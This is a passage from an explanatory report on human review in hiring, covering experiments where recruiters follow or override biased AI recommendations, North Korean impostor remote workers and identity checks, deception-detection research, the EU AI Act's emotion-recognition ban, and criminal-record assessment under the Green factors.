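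To create the applicants, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They then trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. One version, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

Each HR professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if the people she chose had got more sums right. Some participants had no software, some saw grades from the fair version, and some saw grades from the discriminatory version. The researchers told them which version they had and warned that relying on the discriminatory one might lead them to discriminate.

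Participants mostly ignored the advice. Even when the software gave one applicant its strongest recommendation, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair version no more often than the discriminatory one. Afterwards, they rated the two versions about equally fair, despite the warning.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Participants favoured women without software and men with the discriminatory version. With the fair version, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality remained. Reviewers can disregard most of the software's advice and still pass on some of its bias. For example, if software always recommends the man when a man and a woman compete, and people choose him 55% of the time, women's selection rate is 45/55, or 0.82 of men's.

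The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They did seldom follow the software, but the discriminatory version still moved their choices towards men, so they were less independent than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests.

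Participants also had little reason to correct the bias, because the experiment paid them for sums rather than fairness and the discriminatory version gave more profitable advice. In 13 follow-up interviews and workshops, participants saw their job as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Employers that want reviewers to catch discrimination probably have to tell them to do so.

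Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people followed biased advice much more closely. Their 528 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. Each had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often each group got two of the three interviews.

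For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, participants without recommendations favoured white candidates 49% of the time. The researchers then added simulated AI recommendations with moderate or severe bias. The moderately biased recommendations copied the preferences of three real language models, which favoured white candidates about 74% of the time on average. Participants who saw them favoured white candidates 75% of the time. The severely biased recommendations included only the two white candidates, and participants then favoured white candidates 90% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, these figures fell to 25% for moderate bias and 9% for severe bias.

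Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and severe bias slightly less fully. For low-paid jobs, they resisted severe bias a little more but still followed it about 85% of the time. Severe bias therefore did more damage than moderate bias, even though it was easier to notice.

The 90% figure doesn't measure how often people accepted the software's mistakes, because the four main candidates were equally good and no single recommendation was wrong on merit. A reviewer who checked one shortlist would have found no errors. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of shortlists. Participants had to break a tie within four minutes, and following the recommendation was an easy way to do it.

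Participants weren't good judges of the software's influence on them. Among those who said the recommendations weren't important, severe bias against the stereotypical candidates changed choices by about 49 percentage points, although severe bias in their favour changed them by only about four. Previous experience of hiring made no clear difference. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

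Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants which characteristics they valued before showing them any recommendations, and the applicants in each pair differed visibly, so participants had their own reasons for choosing one or the other. Wilson and colleagues had deliberately removed such reasons. Real shortlists contain both kinds of choice, and reviewers are likely to behave more like Wilson's participants when applicants are nearly tied around the pass mark.

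### Catching mistakes without spoiling good advice

Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes only if they know the right answers. For an earlier working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua therefore built CVs from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for a software engineering job and told them to consider only mathematical ability, which the test had measured.

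Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told them how accurate the software was, let them practise with feedback, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

| Software's accuracy | How often recruiters agreed with it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 72% | 20 |
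| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The paper is best known for the idea that better AI makes recruiters careless. The evidence on effort is fairly strong, since recruiters with the 85% software spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the 75% software. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in the table could easily be due to chance. The recruiters with worse software did better on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

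Dell'Acqua's model explains why better software could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, checking a case takes effort she values at 0.2, and a check always finds the truth. If the software is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth the effort, so she checks every case and gets them all right. If it is wrong only 15% of the time, checking is not worth the effort, so she accepts every recommendation, including 15 mistakes in every 100 cases. The reviewer makes the same calculation as an employer deciding which cases to escalate, but she considers the consequences for herself and not for the applicant.

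In the experiment, though, recruiters using software that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the paper. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation the software made.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how many overrides helped and how many hurt. Per 100 CVs, these recruiters overrode the software about 26 times and finished with about 11 fewer right answers than the software alone. That implies that about eight overrides corrected one of the software's 15 mistakes, while about 18 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The estimate is only rough, because the same calculation for the 75% accurate software implies that recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

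Recruiters given nearly perfect software knew that its advice was almost always right, but they still overrode it 15% of the time. Those with more HR experience seem to have gained less from the software than their less experienced colleagues. This pattern fits the hiring records in *Discretion in Hiring*, where recruiters who more often overruled the test made worse hires.

Collins concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That follows if the employer knows that its software is right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua knew this because he had everyone's test results, but an employer with a fit score and no information about the people it rejected usually doesn't know how accurate its software is. The task also suited software unusually well, because the recruiters saw only part of each application and had to judge only mathematical ability. They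 had little opportunity to use the unusual facts that supporters of human decisions care about.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the 75% and 85% groups would replicate. The instructions gave a higher figure for the better software but also described it more warmly, so recruiters may have responded to the wording.

Reviewers who make this many mistakes would weaken the case for escalation. In the earlier call-centre example, a perfect reviewer was worth consulting when the probability that an applicant was unsuitable was between 0.05 and 0.9. If the reviewer is wrong a quarter of the time, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters were with either kind of imperfect software, the range shrinks to 0.2 to 0.52. It may be narrower still, because the doubtful cases that get escalated are harder to judge than the average CV.

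### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

Participants in these experiments could choose only among the candidates they were shown, but recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can also search for others. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

For each vacancy, the company's software recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can consult this list or skip it. She then searches the database herself and contacts about 23 people on average. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

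Kaya and Bogers calculated impact ratios, as bias auditors do, from the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men. To assess the software alone, they calculated what the ratios would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted its highest-ranked candidates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
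| Recruiters who consulted the list | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – people they found in later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce fairer lists than either does alone, but the advantage over recruiters alone is small. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041.

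That small difference may not come from the software, because recruiters decided when to consult the list. They often based this on the industry and on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies probably differed from the start. The software's rankings, which no recruiter had influenced, hint at this. The highest-ranked candidates were slightly more balanced in the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list (0.710) than across all vacancies (0.699).

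Comparing choices within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters consulted the list, the software's top choices had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. This is the best evidence in these studies that people reduce a bias in automated recommendations during real work. The recruiters didn't remove the bias, and they may not have been trying to, since the system hid each candidate's gender. They may have used different criteria from the software, which could have learned recruiters' habits from the years when they still saw names and photographs.

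A more balanced list isn't necessarily more accurate. The ratio compares all women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know which of the people it contacted were hired. However, vacancies with more balanced lists got no fewer positive replies from the people contacted. Large gaps remained even with recruiters involved. Women were less likely than men to be contacted in 85% of job categories, including childcare, where women had submitted most of the CVs.

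Balanced recommendations don't guarantee balanced choices either. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which software gave people lists with equal numbers of men and women. The lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't see

The Danish recruiters knew when they were looking at a recommendation, but much of the software recruiters now use influences their decisions without recommending anyone. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it writes the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides that recruiters use to form what feels like their own judgement. One of their interviewees called herself "the deciding factor". The recruiter mentioned earlier, whose scoring guides come from Gemini, said his organisation didn't use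 AI for any real decisions.

That same recruiter said his team had ranked candidates with an AI-generated rubric that nobody had checked, and only later realised that its seventh item covered something the interviewers had never asked about. Even a careful review of the candidates' scores wouldn't have corrected this, because they followed the rubric correctly. Somebody needed to compare the rubric with the job before the interviews began.

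Some interviewees were also losing the knowledge they would need to disagree with the software. One let ChatGPT write her screening questions about unfamiliar technologies, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". A junior recruiter was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Neither is likely to notice if the software summarises a candidate's plausible but wrong technical answer as a strength.

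Distrust of AI can make judgement worse too. Several recruiters had grown suspicious of polished CVs that a chatbot might have written, and relied more on instinct or on whether someone seemed to fit the company's culture. That may help them resist a misleading score, but it also gives their own biases more influence. One chief executive, by contrast, didn't want to hire an applicant because a member of her team already knew the woman, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on a practical exercise. Anyone counting overrides would record this as a person deferring to the software, but she seems to have been right to do so.

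These accounts suggest how people can lose control, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their 22 interviewees, and they selected people who already used generative AI in hiring.

### Time, stakes and missing applicants

Reviewers are more likely to correct software when they have time to form their own view. Wilson's participants had less than a minute for each CV, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 to 30 seconds. At Jobindex, the people recruiters contacted were more evenly balanced between men and women than the people in their search results. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to more careful consideration, and suspect that the balance varied from month to month because recruiters had instructions to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. They didn't test either explanation, and none of these studies compared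 reviewers given different amounts of time.

Participants in the experiments had little at stake. The HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study earned about €6 on average, and Wilson's participants received $8.65 whatever they chose. Nobody had to work with the person they picked or explain the decision to a rejected applicant. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, or more willing to accept a recommendation they can blame later. None of these studies compared high stakes with low ones, so they can't show which would happen.

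In one respect, the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers correct the software in practice. Participants saw every applicant, including those the software had marked down, so they could have chosen a good one it had underrated. Recruiters who see only the applicants the software let through can't do this.

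## Impostor applicants: who can judge identity and intent before access is given

The recruiters in those experiments had to pick the best candidate, and none of the candidates was pretending to be somebody else. An impostor may have an excellent CV, interview well and do the job competently, so neither a fit score nor a skills interview gives the employer a reason to refuse him. The danger is the access he gains once hired, so the employer has to find out who he is and what he intends. A reviewer who is good at judging skill may be bad at judging identity and intent.

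### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea's government directs thousands of skilled IT workers to take remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the government takes 85–90% of what they earn, which helps pay for its nuclear weapons. Some work from North Korea and others from countries such as China and Russia. The US Treasury recently sanctioned a man who leads a delegation of these workers in Russia and makes sure they meet their financial targets, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*.

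The North Korean workers depend on paid helpers in the employer's country. A helper may lend his name, appear in an interview, or keep the company's laptop running at his home so that the worker seems to be there. Some helpers don't know whom they are working for. The workers also pass some of their work to freelancers in South Asia and West Africa, so the person named on the CV, the person in the interview and the person doing the job may be three different people.

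Most of these workers want the salary, but many do further damage. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. It earned North Korea over $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One worker also took files covered by arms-export controls from a Californian defence contractor. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that some workers, once discovered, held their employer's data and code to ransom.

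Even an impostor with no interest in spying is likely to leak data. Most of these workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can track the day's work, and the FBI says they almost always take data as a result. The risk extends well beyond defence and technology firms. US prosecutors announced charges against 14 people in October 2026, and the companies affected included some in health care, retail and manufacturing, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud*. In the same month, South Korean police disclosed their first case at a domestic company, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

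On 31 July 2026, the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It asks job platforms to examine identity documents strictly, require in-person interviews and look for suspicious accounts. Its warning signs for employers include a face that doesn't match the photo ID, a refusal to appear on video, a request for payment in cryptocurrency, and an account that several people appear to share. Several of these signs have innocent explanations, and the alert treats a combination of them as grounds for suspicion.

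### What 21,645 interviews did and didn't stop

Nisos (2026), a security vendor that sells investigations of this kind, studied one group of up to 22 North Korean workers after a suspected member applied for a job at Nisos. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the group sent at least 166,893 applications to US companies, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers. That is about 984 interviews per worker, or roughly five every working day.

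Interviews didn't stop the scheme, since the group got 76 offers with salaries from about $55,000 to $230,000. But it needed about 285 interviews for each offer, and the figures don't show why the other interviews failed. Some interviewers may have become suspicious, while others may have thought the applicant weak or preferred someone else. Many applications probably led to more than one interview, so the group's chance of an offer from a company that interviewed one of its applicants was better than one in 285.

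In a rough comparison with ordinary applicants, the group seems to have done well early in the hiring process but badly later. It got about 13 interviews for every 100 applications, whereas The Irish Times reported that only five applications in 100 reach an interview. Yet it sent about 2,200 applications for each offer, compared with Ashby's average of 291 for each hire. Remote software jobs may attract unusually many applicants, and repeated interviews inflate the group's interview figure. Still, the group's CVs don't seem to have been the obstacle. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes CV generators that produced thousands of tailored applications, and software that matches CVs to job descriptions is likely to favour them.

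A recruiter could hardly have recognised this group from a single CV. Software that compares applications can detect the same phone number or work history under several names, a pattern the FBI advises employers to look for. At this stage a person adds little to detecting impostors, although someone has to find out whether a shared phone number belongs to one impostor or to two real applicants, such as a married couple.

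### Judging honesty from behaviour

Research on lying gives little reason to expect an experienced interviewer to sense that something is wrong during an interview. *In their own words* summarises a meta-analysis of 206 studies, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or outside help. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, partly because people tend to assume that others are being honest, which is sensible in ordinary life because most people usually are.

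Professional experience doesn't seem to help much in detecting lies. Police officers, judges and others whose work might be expected to make them good at it averaged 54.5% accuracy, and novices 53.3%, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

Liars don't behave very differently from anyone else, although people around the world expect them to fidget and avoid eye contact. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* cites an analysis of 158 possible signs of lying, in which nearly 75% had no relationship with lying and most of the rest had only a weak one. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of work have found no reliable non-verbal sign, and that the popular theory of fleeting "micro-expressions" has no scientific support.

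Looking for signs of nervousness can make judgement worse. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which people playing smugglers seemed less nervous than people with nothing to hide. Observers who said they had paid attention to nervous behaviour were right only 39.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. The same could easily happen in job interviews, since an honest applicant who badly needs the job has good reason to be nervous, while a worker from the Nisos group might be calm after hundreds of interviews.

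What people say is more informative than how they look. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. The FBI therefore suggests casual questions about where applicants live and studied, which are hard to prepare for. These questions are less useful if software supplies the answers during the call, as it did for some of the Nisos group. Details are most useful when the employer can check them with someone else, for example by asking who the applicant's last manager was and then calling that company.

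Some interviewers have tried to test loyalty directly. In a video that spread online in April 2026, an interviewer asked a suspected North Korean applicant to insult Kim Jong-un, the country's leader. The applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call, according to The Korea Times. The test may well have worked on him, but a hired helper from another country could easily pass it, and an honest applicant might refuse such a bizarre request. Using the test only on people who look or sound Korean also creates a discrimination problem.

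When faces and voices may be faked, the interviewer is judging the video rather than the person's honesty. In July 2025 the FBI suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, since this may make AI-generated video malfunction. The FBI gave no success rate, and the makers of face-swapping software can fix a glitch once it is widely known. A bad connection can also make an honest person's video look strange.

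Even perfect detection of synthetic video, by a person or by software, would miss a helper who appears with his own face and voice. An employer learns more by checking whether the person on screen matches the identity document and is the same person who later turns up to work.

### Software that claims to read emotions

In the European Union, it would probably be illegal for an employer to use AI to judge an applicant's honesty from their face or voice. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban also protects candidates during recruitment and new employees on probation. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes,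 but they show how the Commission reads the law.

The ban concerns inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm. An AI interviewer that rated an applicant's enthusiasm from her tone of voice would break it. Software that compared her written answers with her CV would not, because the guidelines exclude inferences from text. Software that matched her face to a passport photograph would not break the ban either, provided it didn't also infer how she felt. These tools may still have to meet other legal requirements.

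Lie detection is a slightly harder case because dishonesty isn't an emotion. The Commission says the ban covers software that infers "emotions or intentions". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the article itself mentions only emotions, and considers it unclear whether inferring intentions is also banned. In practice, software that finds signs of deceit in a trembling voice would probably have to infer fear or stress to do so. The safety exception wouldn't allow such software either, since the guidelines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, limit it to protecting life and health and exclude fraud prevention.

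The AI Act's explanation for the ban includes serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same doubts apply to an interviewer who relies on instinct. She may still legally mark an applicant down for seeming shifty, so long as she doesn't discriminate, but the research gives her little reason to think she is right. Replacing the software with a person would satisfy the ban without improving the judgement.

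### Why a flag should start a check

Even evidence that is better than demeanour produces many false alarms when impostors are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 applicants for remote jobs are impostors. The employer's test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of impostors, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of honest applicants. This accuracy would be very good for a test of this kind.

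| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Honest applicants (9,950) | about 498 | about 9,452 |

The test flags about 543 people, and only 45 of them, or one in 12, are impostors. If the employer rejected everyone flagged, it would reject about 498 honest people and still let five impostors continue. If only five of the 10,000 applicants were impostors, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

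An interviewer's sense of who is lying would do far worse. If interviewers spotted impostors as often as people spotted lies in the meta-analysis, they would suspect about 24 of the 50 impostors. They would also suspect 39% of the honest applicants, nearly 3,900 people. Only 0.6% of those under suspicion would be impostors, hardly more than the 0.5% among all applicants. Real interviewers surely suspect fewer people, but they would then miss more impostors.

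A flag is still useful as a reason for a closer check. Suppose a second check catches 90% of impostors and wrongly fails 1% of honest applicants. Of the 543 people flagged, about 41 impostors and five honest people would fail it, so nearly nine in ten of those who failed would be impostors. The employer still needs to hear an explanation before it refuses anyone, because otherwise the five honest people would lose their chance of the job. For example, an applicant's face might have changed because of illness.

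This calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same forged licence, an impostor who passes the first will probably pass the second.

The employer could also leave the thorough check until it is ready to make offers. At Ashby's average of 291 applications for each hire, 10,000 applications lead to about 34 hires. If each check takes an hour, checking everyone about to receive an offer takes about 34 hours, compared with 543 for checking every applicant with a flag. It also catches impostors whom the first test missed, and spares thousands of people from sending identity documents to a company that won't hire them. However, recruiters may already have wasted hours interviewing impostors, and honest applicants may have lost those interview slots. For the insurer's systems administrator, waiting until the offer seems worth these drawbacks, as long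 as the insurer completes the check before giving the new hire any passwords.

### Documents, references and physical presence

A 2025 case shows that detecting an impostor depends on what the employer compares. John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old employee of a US defence contractor, let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for jobs. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports at least 88 applications and nine offers. According to a Korean-language report by Voice of America, at least ten companies had shown interest, so nearly all of them offered a job.

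One of them hired the false Kurrle as a software engineer on a military AI project and sent a laptop to the real Kurrle's home. On a later video call to check that he was eligible to work, the company noticed that the man on the screen didn't match Kurrle's age or appearance. It dismissed him before he had done any work on the military contract.

A human check worked here by comparing a face with an identity, without anyone having to judge the man's intentions. Face-matching software could perhaps have raised the same alarm. A search of official records wouldn't have helped much, because Kurrle and his clearance were real. The human check came late, after the company had sent the laptop and given 32 hours of paid onboarding. Another employer paid one of Kurrle's co-conspirators for about three weeks of work.

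Documents and references can also be faked. The group that Nisos studied obtained driving licences by fraud and altered the photographs to match whoever would appear in the interview. Its members also acted as references for one another. A good reference therefore proves nothing if the applicant supplied the referee's phone number. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, recommends that employers find the contact details for references themselves. The FBI advises employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities. A person can do this well because a former manager may mention something that a form would not cover, such as that the real employee retired two years ago.

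Meeting the applicant in person provides stronger evidence, but not proof. In 2025 the FBI recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible. By October 2026 it was warning that the workers paid Americans to take drug tests and submit fingerprints for them. A successful meeting shows that a real person turned up, but not that the same person will do the job. The employer can reduce this risk by keeping an image from the interview and comparing it with the person who joins later meetings. It can also hand over the laptop in person to someone with photo ID.

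These checks are still worth making because they are hard to defeat repeatedly. A worker abroad can sit five video interviews a day, but each in-person meeting needs a helper in the right city who is willing to risk prison. Kurrle faces up to 20 years, and the two men whom a US court sentenced in April 2026 received nine years and nearly eight. So even if some impostors could beat a check, it may still stop a scheme that depends on thousands of interviews. It would be less effective against an attacker who targeted one company and could afford a convincing helper.

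The FBI now recommends several layers of checks throughout employment, which it calls "identity in depth", because no single sign reliably identifies an impostor. This advice is based on investigations, and the FBI doesn't report how many impostors each layer catches or how many honest people it stops.

### The same checks for everyone in a role

The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which can harm honest employees and shut out qualified applicants. These errors won't affect everyone equally. An interviewer looking for North Koreans may start to doubt applicants with Korean names or foreign accents, and some official advice could encourage this. In January 2025, the FBI told employers to look for typos and noted that North Korean workers often claim to have studied outside the United States. Typos and foreign study are both common among honest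 immigrants. The July 2026 alert lists unnatural language as a warning sign but acknowledges that language models can now produce convincing text. Unnatural language is therefore becoming less useful for detecting impostors, but relying on it is still just as unfair to people writing in a second language.

US law restricts how far an employer can act on such suspicions. Welling and colleagues explain that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions based on race or national origin, while immigration law forbids some discrimination by citizenship. They advise employers to decide which roles need extra checks based on the access each role gives, and then apply those checks to every applicant for similar roles. The insurer should ask every prospective systems administrator to show photo ID on a live call, including applicants with local accents whom the manager already likes.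 This also makes the check more effective, because a prejudiced interviewer would otherwise let a helper with a local accent through unchecked.

The same reasoning applies to deciding when to investigate further. Conflicting identity records or an unexplained request to send the laptop elsewhere are objective grounds that the employer can record. An interviewer's feeling that someone "didn't seem American" is not good evidence, and it is risky to write in the file.

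Security advice and legal advice partly conflict. The FBI says that requiring a US passport or several identity documents can make things harder for impostors. But Welling and colleagues warn employers not to ask for more documents than the law requires when they complete Form I-9, which confirms that a new employee may work in the United States. They also warn against hiring only citizens without a legal basis. Non-citizens who are entitled to work in the country generally can't get a US passport. An employer can avoid much of this conflict by accepting any valid government photo ID and checking that it matches the person. Lists of suspicious names are a poor alternative, because the FBI says they are unreliable and may harm victims of identity theft whose stolen names appear on them.

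Uniform checks can still put some people at a disadvantage. Refusing to appear on video is one of the July alert's warning signs, but an applicant may refuse because of a disability or because she has no private room. The employer could let every applicant choose between a video call and an in-person meeting, which would give her another way to prove her identity without making the check easier to avoid.

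### Access in stages

An employer that can't settle every doubt before the start date can limit a new employee's access. The FBI advises giving no system access until the background check is complete. After that, it recommends least privilege, which gives each person only the access the job requires. It also advises employers to watch for unusual connections and to repeat identity checks throughout a remote worker's employment.

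For the insurer's administrator, this could mean starting in a test system with no customer data. Once the insurer has confirmed his identity and past jobs, he could work on live systems with a second administrator approving major changes. He might never get sole control of both the logs and the backups. These limits reduce the harm of a wrongful admission (*A* in the earlier escalation formula), so the insurer doesn't have to turn an honest applicant away over a small doubt. The same limits should apply to every new administrator, for the same reasons as the identity checks.

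Time in the job shouldn't be enough to unlock the next stage of access. An impostor who wants a salary has good reason to work well for months, so good performance is weak evidence of who he is. The worker who took the defence contractor's files had access to them for about ten weeks, from January to early April 2024, and many probation periods last longer than that. Somebody should complete a specific check before each increase in access.

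Staged access can't prevent every harm from hiring an impostor, who can still record whatever appears on his screen. US sanctions law also imposes strict liability, as Welling and colleagues explain, so an employer can be penalized for paying a North Korean worker even if it didn't know who he was. The identity check therefore has to come before the first payday, even if the new employee has little access.

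Impostors can easily avoid these checks by applying for contract work. Kapko reports that the North Koreans concentrate on contractor jobs because they face the fewest obstacles there. If an agency supplies the administrator, the insurer may never have interviewed him or seen his documents. Before issuing passwords, the insurer should find out which checks the agency made or repeat them itself.

Once a new employee starts work, colleagues may notice things that no hiring check could reveal. His manager may realise that the man in Monday's meeting isn't the man she interviewed. Payroll may see him change bank accounts repeatedly, and the security team may find remote-control software on his laptop. Each sign might have an innocent explanation, and each may seem too minor to report. The FBI recommends that these teams share what they know, since the signs are much stronger evidence in combination.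 Software can combine them and suspend an account within seconds, which is sensible if somebody is copying the customer database at that moment, and the suspension can be reversed the same afternoon. Before the insurer dismisses him, a person with access to all the evidence should put it to him and listen to his answer, because he may be one of the honest employees whom the test flagged.

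## Criminal records and security clearances: which cases go to a person

Long before current AI, American employers used fixed rules to decide which applicants were too risky, and courts and officials had to work out when a person should review a case. With criminal records, the problem was rules that rejected people automatically. For security clearances, by contrast, the Pentagon lets software approve a file but not refuse one.

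### The Green factors

Buck Green, a Black man, applied to the Missouri Pacific Railroad for a job as a clerk. He had failed to get recognition as a conscientious objector and had gone to prison for refusing military induction, according to the law review comment *Conviction Records as Barriers to Employment*. The railroad rejected him under what Judge Bright (1975) described as an absolute policy against hiring anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence. This was a knock-out rule applied by clerks rather than software.

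The appeals court found that the rule excluded 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white ones, and held that it broke Title VII. The rule would probably have passed an outcome audit of the kind New York City requires. The disparity is obvious only in the refusal rates, but the audit's impact ratio compares the rates at which applicants got past the rule. Those were 947 in 1,000 for Black applicants and 978 in 1,000 for white ones, which gives a ratio of 0.97.

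The case came back to the court two years later. Stuart (1977), in *Buck Green, Etc. v. Missouri Pacific Railroad Company, a Corporation*, repeated that the railroad could not use convictions as an absolute bar, but could consider them if it weighed the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the conviction or sentence, and the nature of the job. These became known as the Green factors.

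An employer could turn the factors into another automatic rule, such as a list of which offences count for which jobs and for how many years. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, accepted such lists in its 2012 guidance but recommended an individual assessment as well. In that assessment, the employer tells the applicant that his record may exclude him, gives him a chance to explain, and considers what he says. The EEOC did not claim that Title VII always requires this.

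The guidance's standing in late 2026 is uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the EEOC couldn't treat it as binding, and a 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules with unequal effects, such as Green's. *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action* (Paretti and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the commission rescinded two documents on affirmative action in June 2026. Neither concerned criminal records, but the commission is discarding older positions and might discard this one too. Even then, rejected applicants could still bring such cases themselves under Title VII.

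New York City and California give applicants firmer protection. Most private employers there can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. To withdraw the offer, a New York City employer must weigh factors set by state law, which include the three from Green, the applicant's age at the time of the offense and any evidence of rehabilitation. It must also give the applicant its written analysis and hold the job open for at least five business days to allow a reply. California employers must likewise assess each applicant individually using the Green factors, give written notice and allow at least five business days for a response.

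The timing matters as much as the factors. After a conditional offer, the employer has one person's record to consider instead of several hundred, so it can have someone review it properly.

### A ten-year-old theft

Suppose a 32-year-old applicant stole $600 from the shop where he worked when he was 22. He pleaded guilty, finished a year's probation and has had no trouble since. He applies for two jobs, one moving pallets in a warehouse and one processing payments at the insurer.

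The offence and the time passed are the same for both. Stealing from an employer is more relevant to either job than refusing induction was to a clerk's, but ten years is a long time. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura studied people first arrested in New York in 1980. For those arrested for burglary at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to the average for their age after about four years. This suggests that an old conviction loses much of its value as a warning, although the study didn't measure theft at work specifically.

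The jobs differ in what he could do if he were dishonest. In the warehouse, he would handle bulky goods in front of cameras. If wrongly hiring him would do about as much harm as wrongly rejecting him, then under the earlier formula, *R*/(*R* + *A*), the warehouse should refuse him only if he is more likely than not to be dishonest. A single old theft is far too little evidence of that, so the warehouse should hire him.

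In the payments job he could change a supplier's bank details and send money to himself. If wrongful admission (*A*) is 20 times worse than wrongful rejection (*R*), a probability of theft above about 5% is enough to refuse him. The insurer may not know whether his is above or below that, so it should ask him what happened and call whoever has employed him since. Five years of handling cash without a shortage would be better evidence than the conviction. The insurer could also require a second person to release each payment. If that reduced *A* to five times *R*, the limit would rise to about 17%.

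Whoever does the assessment needs to know the actual duties, because job titles can mislead. A job in a warehouse full of phones or prescription drugs may carry more risk than a payments job that only involves matching invoices.

### Somebody else's conviction

A conviction that turns up in a background check may not be the applicant's. Background-check firms usually search court records by name and date of birth, which isn't enough to identify someone with a common name. If 20,000 adults share a name and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, each of them shares a date of birth with about one of the others, on average. Software that reports every match will sometimes attribute a stranger's record to an honest applicant.

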